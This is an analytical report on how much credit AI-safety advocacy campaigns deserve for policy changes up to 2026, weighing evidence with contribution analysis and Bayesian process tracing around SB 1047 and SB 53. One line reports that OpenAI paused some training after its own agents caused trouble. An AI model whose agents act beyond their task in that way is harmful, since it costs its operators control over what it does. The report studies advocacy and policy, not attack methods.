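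Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argued that people had been "striking matches for years" but the public had not been receptive. By September, the Hugging Face hack and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids, had convinced many outsiders that AI mattered. Fear is also a simple story that is hard to ignore. The timing explains why Saunders and Sharma, who both spoke before the hack, had less effect. A closer comparison would be Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, but he joined METR and posted his own warning only later.

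Coxon worked on pretraining, which a former colleague described as "building the brain", and he was not known as a safety advocate. The public may therefore have found him harder to dismiss than someone whose job focused on AI risks.

Coxon told the Hindustan Times that he decided to leave on his own and then took advice from friends and people in AI safety. They quickly amplified his post, as did a network of researchers at non-profits that had long warned of catastrophe. Lambert reported that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspected that he had asked advocacy groups to share the post. A popular podcast also released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project that day. Lambert called this "opportunistic media coordination" but did not think a mass political campaign was behind it, because nobody involved had known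 how widely the post would spread.

*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) went further, arguing that effective altruists orchestrated the episode. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and it has paid for much AI safety work. Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build human-level AI, pointed out that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology that had reportedly received grants from the movement's funds. In 2022 Coxon reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who later gave MIRI $10 million. Goertzel concluded that Coxon was a "doomer" who had joined the AI companies to change them and then waited for a good time to act.

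Goertzel's evidence shows that Coxon knew people in the movement and probably shared its worries before he worked in AI. Coxon says openly that reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school shaped his views. But a scholarship four years earlier is weak evidence that anyone planned his resignation. Goertzel himself called the exact sum "online gossip" and thought Coxon's fears were sincere. The claim that Coxon joined the companies to change them also fits poorly with his work there. He spent three years making models more capable, and a friend failed to persuade him to give up pretraining for the sake of safety.

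The safety network made a "plausible contribution" to the spread of Coxon's message. Its members clearly promoted the post, but they had also shared earlier warnings that spread far less.

### The online backlash

Within days, dozens of accounts on X were attacking Coxon and the groups that supported him. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some tied AI safety to the "woke left", and others criticised METR or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack had circulated before the resignation and became much more common after it.

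Johnston traced much of the activity to people linked to the AI industry and the White House. Some of it came from accounts connected with the super PAC Leading the Future and its backer Andreessen Horowitz. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Johnston found the accounts by searching for people who made these arguments, so his sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry. He runs a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, and he acknowledged that well-funded groups were also promoting warnings about AI. Several of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left dismissed the warnings as industry hype. His data are good evidence that industry figures amplified the backlash, but not that they created it.

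On 25 September Johnston wrote that the backlash was "in many ways" working, and cited the White House's part in it. Four days later Trump signed the accord, in which six companies promised to let outside evaluators check their safeguards.

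## How much of the change the campaigns can be credited with

The September 2026 calls to slow AI are the last of the eight cases. The table compares each campaign's main goal with the result and gives the strongest explanation for the result that doesn't involve the campaign. Where a campaign missed its goal, the credit grade applies to the smaller result in the last column.

| Case | Main stated goal | Result by December 2026 | Strongest rival explanation | Credit |
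|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's 2023 letter | Six-month pause above GPT-4 | No pause; EU rules for general-purpose models in force | The spread of ChatGPT | Plausible, for the EU rules |
| SB 1047's sponsors | Binding precautions and liability in California | Vetoed; SB 53 requires safety plans and incident reports | Companies already did most of what SB 53 requires | Documented for two sponsors of SB 53, plausible for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
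| Center for AI Policy | Federal licences, audits and emergency powers | No law; three similar proposals in Congress | The AI incidents of summer 2026 | No evidence |
| MIRI | International halt | No halt or treaty; Congress discusses the risk | The incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation | Plausible, for spreading the argument |
| PauseAI | Treaty to pause AI | Four summits and no binding limits | Host governments' own interests | No evidence for the summits; plausible for Google's early access for British testers |
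| ControlAI | British law, then a worldwide ban on superintelligence | No law; debates, and a bill without government support | The incidents of 2026 | Plausible, for the debates and Andy Burnham's G20 plan |
| Public concern (several groups) | More worry about AI, especially extinction | General concern up since 2022; concern about extinction no higher than in 2023 | ChatGPT, then fear for jobs | Plausible, for the rise in 2023 |
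| Calls to slow AI | Pacing by companies and governments | Outside evaluators and short delays; no common limit | More capable models and the Hugging Face hack | Plausible, for the spread of Coxon's warning |

Most of the grades are "plausible", which could mean anything from a decisive push to a coincidence. Evaluators have methods for narrowing that range.

### Judging causes without a control group

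A randomised experiment like YouGov's is impossible for a law, because nobody can observe California both with and without SB 1047. Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* combines the two methods in its title for situations like this.

Contribution analysis starts with a theory of change, which sets out each step by which a campaign was supposed to produce its result. The evaluator asks whether the theory was plausible, whether the campaign did what it planned, whether each expected step followed, and what other influences were at work. If the theory holds up, the campaign counts as a contributory cause, meaning an essential part of the combination of causes that produced the result. PauseAI, for example, held its protests and wrote its letters, but governments have not begun to negotiate a treaty, so the next steps in its theory have not followed.

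Itad (2021), an evaluation consultancy, advises using contribution analysis to study the roles that different groups played, but not to calculate a return on investment. Evaluators also apply the method in different ways, and the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* warns of uncertainty about which claims the method can support.

Process tracing provides tests for weighing evidence. Befani and Mayne imagine a programme that trains teachers to support girls better, after which the girls' test scores rise. A rival explanation is that the local garment factory closed and the girls had more time to study. If the factory is still open, that explanation is ruled out. This is a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain possible. Passing proves little, since the factory could have closed without affecting anyone's scores.

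In a smoking-gun test, the evaluator looks for evidence that only one cause would be likely to leave. Finding it nearly proves that this cause contributed, although others may have too. Not finding it weakens the case for that cause only slightly, because many real causes leave no such evidence.

For a campaign, a hoop test might be whether officials had heard of it before they decided. PauseAI's claim about the Bletchley Park summit nearly fails this test, because Britain announced the summit so soon after the group's first protest. A smoking gun might be an official's private note naming the campaign as the reason, or an odd phrase from the campaign's draft that reappears in the law. Wang (2026) recommends looking for evidence like that phrase, treating detailed features of an outcome as traces of its cause.

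Most evidence is weaker than a smoking gun, but an evaluator can still weigh it with Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the campaign contributed ÷ chance of it if the campaign did not)

Under the formula, a group's claim of success barely changes the odds that it contributed, because it would probably make the claim either way. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes a use of this approach on an advocacy campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

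### A worked example: SB 1047 and SB 53

The question is whether the SB 1047 campaign, meaning the bill and the public effort behind it, helped cause SB 53, or whether SB 53 came entirely from other pressures. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* mentions several such pressures: most frontier companies had signed the EU's code of practice, most already published similar documents, and polls suggested that taking on the technology companies could help Newsom if he ran for president.

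If the campaign contributed to SB 53, officials should have reacted to SB 1047 before they designed the new law, and details of SB 1047 should reappear in it. If the campaign did not contribute, SB 53 should follow company practice, officials should give reasons unrelated to SB 1047, and the two bills should be no more alike than any two bills on the same subject.

The evidence is consistent with the claim that the SB 1047 campaign helped lead Newsom to commission a report from outside experts, but it doesn't prove it. In his veto message, Newsom wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about the threats from AI, so he knew the campaign's argument when he turned to the experts. The claim would be very doubtful if he had commissioned the report before Wiener introduced the bill.

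The likelihoods in the next table are illustrative. They are rough judgements chosen to show the method, and nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | Chance if the campaign contributed | Chance if it did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom announced the expert group on the day of the veto | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |
| An early version of SB 53 reused specific parts of SB 1047 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| SB 53 mostly requires what large companies already did | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
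| Newsom's signing message does not mention SB 1047 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| A sponsor describes SB 53 as the result of its campaign | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first row has the highest ratio because of the timing. Newsom might have consulted experts on AI at some point anyway, but he had little reason to announce the consultation that day unless he was responding to the bill.

The second row relies on *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis from April 2025, two months before the experts' final report. SB 53 then consisted of whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a public computing cluster that SB 1047 had proposed under the same name. It covered only developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model, the same figure as in SB 1047. The ratio is only 3 because Wiener wrote both bills and might have returned to these ideas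 without the campaign.

The next two rows favour the rival hypothesis. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom credited the experts' report and pointed to the lack of federal rules. He did not mention SB 1047, but this is weak evidence because governors seldom praise bills they have vetoed. Wiener did not mention it either in his statement in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025), and he thanked Newsom for convening the experts. Three weeks later, however, in *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener discussed the lessons he had learned from the fight over SB 1047.

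The last row is the sponsors' own account. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) calls the law the conclusion of a "multi-year campaign". The group would probably have written this whether or not the campaign helped the law pass.

The table leaves out the experts' conclusions because they could support either hypothesis. Transformer observed that their recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed, except on legal liability. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, had vocally opposed SB 1047, according to Fortune (2024). The campaign may have shaped the debate even for its opponents, or the policies may have been sensible enough that any expert group would have chosen them.

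Multiplying the five ratios gives about 10. Someone who began with even odds would end at 10 to 1, or about 91 per cent. A sceptic who began at 10 per cent would end at about 53 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the chance of Newsom announcing the group that day without the campaign's influence were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the person who began with even odds would end at 71 per cent. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, but the first two rows may both reflect the same two politicians continuing an argument. Dropping the second row and keeping 0.1 in the first gives 77 per cent. Making both changes gives 45 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent the person started with.

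Direct evidence of the campaign's influence would make these choices matter much less. An example would be a memo from the governor's staff saying that he needed a new law because of SB 1047. If the chance of finding such a memo were 20 per cent with the campaign's influence and 0.5 per cent without it, finding one would raise the probability that the campaign had influence from 91 per cent to more than 99 per cent. A thorough search that found nothing would lower that probability only slightly, from 91 per cent to 89 per cent.

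Wiener might have written SB 1047 without its three sponsors, which lowers their share of the credit. Astral Codex Ten cites a New York Times report that he got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, but says the bill owed much of its detail and support to the sponsors. If there is an 80 per cent chance that they mattered to SB 1047, there is about a 73 per cent chance that they also mattered to SB 53 through it.

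These figures don't measure the probability that California would have had no such law without the campaign. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* explains that the method can show how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the cause's net effect. Newsom would probably have answered SB 1047 with an expert group even if a similar law had been coming anyway, so the strongest row in the table is almost useless for estimating that probability.

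The EU agreed duties for the most advanced AI models before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California, so a government could adopt such duties without his bill. New York is a poor test of what would have happened without SB 1047, because the bill also inspired New York's RAISE Act, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Cheap requests and costly ones

Narrow requests generally did better than broad ones. Lawmakers accepted safety plans and incident reports, and Anthropic let in outside evaluators, but no government agreed to a halt, a treaty or a ban on superintelligence. Some narrow requests also failed. FLI's proposed six-month pause had a deadline and a threshold, but no leading company agreed to it. The British government rejected ControlAI's proposal for an emergency shutdown power.

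The burden a proposal placed on companies better explains which proposals became law. SB 1047 is the best test because one campaign put a long list of requests to one legislature and one governor. The requests that returned in SB 53 were mostly ones that companies had largely accepted. Opposition also depended on the burden. The Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition in April 2025, when SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. Companies objected again after Wiener added duties for them, though mostly in private, according to Transformer.

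Credit is hard to judge because the requests that are easiest to meet are also the most likely to be met without a campaign. A group that asks only for what companies already do can have a high success rate while changing very little.

Some campaigners argue that sweeping demands help milder ones by making them look moderate. But staff at the Center for AI Policy found that mentioning a ban ended meetings. By autumn 2026, members of Congress were circulating both a ban and three milder proposals. The milder proposals had other causes, so this is weak evidence that the proposed ban helped them.

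### Who gets named

Even when a decision-maker names a campaign, which should be the easiest case for documenting credit, this often shows only that the campaign got attention. The European lawmakers who answered FLI's letter had taken up the subject before the letter appeared. Representative Brad Sherman held up MIRI's book at a hearing, but he too had taken up the subject before the book came out.

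The only "documented" grade is based on a formal record, the California legislature's list of SB 53's sponsors. Congress has no equivalent list, and the Center for AI Policy followed Washington convention by not naming the offices that had accepted its edits. The grades therefore partly reflect how each legislature keeps records, and they may understate the Center's influence or overstate a listed sponsor's.

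Politicians also prefer to credit each other. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Bruce Reed of the advocacy group Common Sense Media wrote that Wiener and Newsom's working group "deserve great credit", without mentioning the sponsors. But an outside account based partly on Politico's reporting, Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*, lists Encode's organising of young people among the forces behind the law, alongside the two politicians' ambitions.

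### Campaign effort and outside shocks

In six of the eight cases, the strongest rival explanation for the change includes a new AI product or an incident, and the timing supports it. General concern among Americans jumped around the release of ChatGPT, then stayed flat while the campaigns grew. In 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, the companies began to discuss pacing, more British politicians backed a ban, and members of Congress sought out MIRI.

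The main exception is SB 53, which became law ten months before the hack. No comparable disaster occurred between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. Models did improve that year, and the experts thought this made action more urgent, but the law is more closely tied to two years of drafting and lobbying than to any single event.

### Why the evidence flatters the campaigns

Much of the evidence comes from the campaigns themselves, and some groups described their goals differently after the results were known. FLI's president did this with the pause, and PauseAI did it with the Bletchley Park summit.

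The evidence also favors groups that survived. A group that closes stops publishing its achievements, and one that fails in its first months may leave no record at all. Only one of the eight cases, the Center for AI Policy, involves a group that shut down, and much of its record comes from its former director's appeal for funds. Donors who judge advocacy by well-known groups will probably expect too much of a new one.

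Several groups may claim the same result. In its statement, Economic Security California Action credits the "multi-year campaign" to Wiener, itself and the two other sponsors of SB 53, but not to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047. If a law needed both a skilled author and a well-organised sponsor, each can truthfully say that the law would not exist without them, so a donor who adds up such claims will count the same law more than once.

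Officials seldom say who persuaded them, which can hide the campaigns' influence. Opponents have a reason to exaggerate that influence, as Ben Goertzel may have done in the case of Coxon's resignation.

### Two readings of 2026

The best argument for giving the campaigns a lot of credit is that preparation determines what a shock leads to. After an event like the hacking of a company, politicians turn to proposals that already exist and people who can explain them, and campaigners had spent three years supplying both. ControlAI had a bill ready for Alex Sobel about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the hack, and more than 70 parliamentarians backed it within days. Worried members of Congress went to Nate Soares for answers.

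To prove that they deserve credit for a change, campaigners would have to show that governments reacted differently to the same shock depending on how much groundwork a campaign had done there. The evidence so far is mixed. An unusually large number of British politicians supported a ban, but their government rejected it and wrote its own narrower clause on AI incidents. Britain also did not join the 22 countries that launched a call for compulsory testing, despite ControlAI's more than 160 meetings with its politicians. In Congress, the new proposals left out hardware monitoring, the most distinctive part of the Center for AI Policy's plan.

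Sceptics argue that capable models and frightening incidents would have produced the same changes without the campaigns. OpenAI first paused some of its training after its own agents caused the trouble, and the EU was drafting rules before FLI wrote its letter. To make this case fully, sceptics would have to show that governments and companies with little exposure to the campaigns responded similarly. They would also have to explain SB 53, which came before the incidents, and Sobel's bill, which a campaign group wrote.

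Sceptics also need to say when the changes would have come without the campaigns. A campaign that brings an inevitable law forward by two years has still achieved something, though how much depends on what happens in those two years. For example, SB 53 was in force during the Hugging Face hack, but the state decided that OpenAI did not have to report it.

The campaigns seem to have influenced what legislators proposed more than what governments and companies did. Sobel's bill and the early text of SB 53 are good evidence of their influence on proposals. Incidents and commercial interests usually explain what governments and companies decided at least as well as the campaigns do.

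### Could the campaigns have made things worse?

A campaign can also provoke opposition. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) found that SB 1047 had exposed divisions within the AI community. Transformer reported that two super PACs, Leading the Future and Meta California, launched in August 2025 while SB 53 was before the legislature.

Claims that the campaigns did harm should be tested in the same way as claims that they succeeded. The claim that they provoked the super PACs passes a hoop test, since the super PACs' backers organised after SB 1047 and while similar bills were pending. But companies with so much money at stake would probably have paid for political campaigns at some point anyway. A donor's message naming SB 1047 as the reason would be a smoking gun, but no such message is public. The campaigns' role is therefore also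 a "plausible contribution".

The attempts to override state laws are a similar case. Campaigners gave Congress more state laws to override, but the proposed ten-year moratorium would have covered many AI laws unrelated to catastrophic risk. The attempt also partly backfired when Encode, in a press release, cited the moratorium's defeat as a reason for California to pass SB 53.

A weak law in one state can also lead another state to weaken its own. Governor Kathy Hochul had New York's stricter act amended to resemble SB 53. If the SB 1047 campaign deserves credit for SB 53, it also bears some responsibility for the weakening of New York's act.
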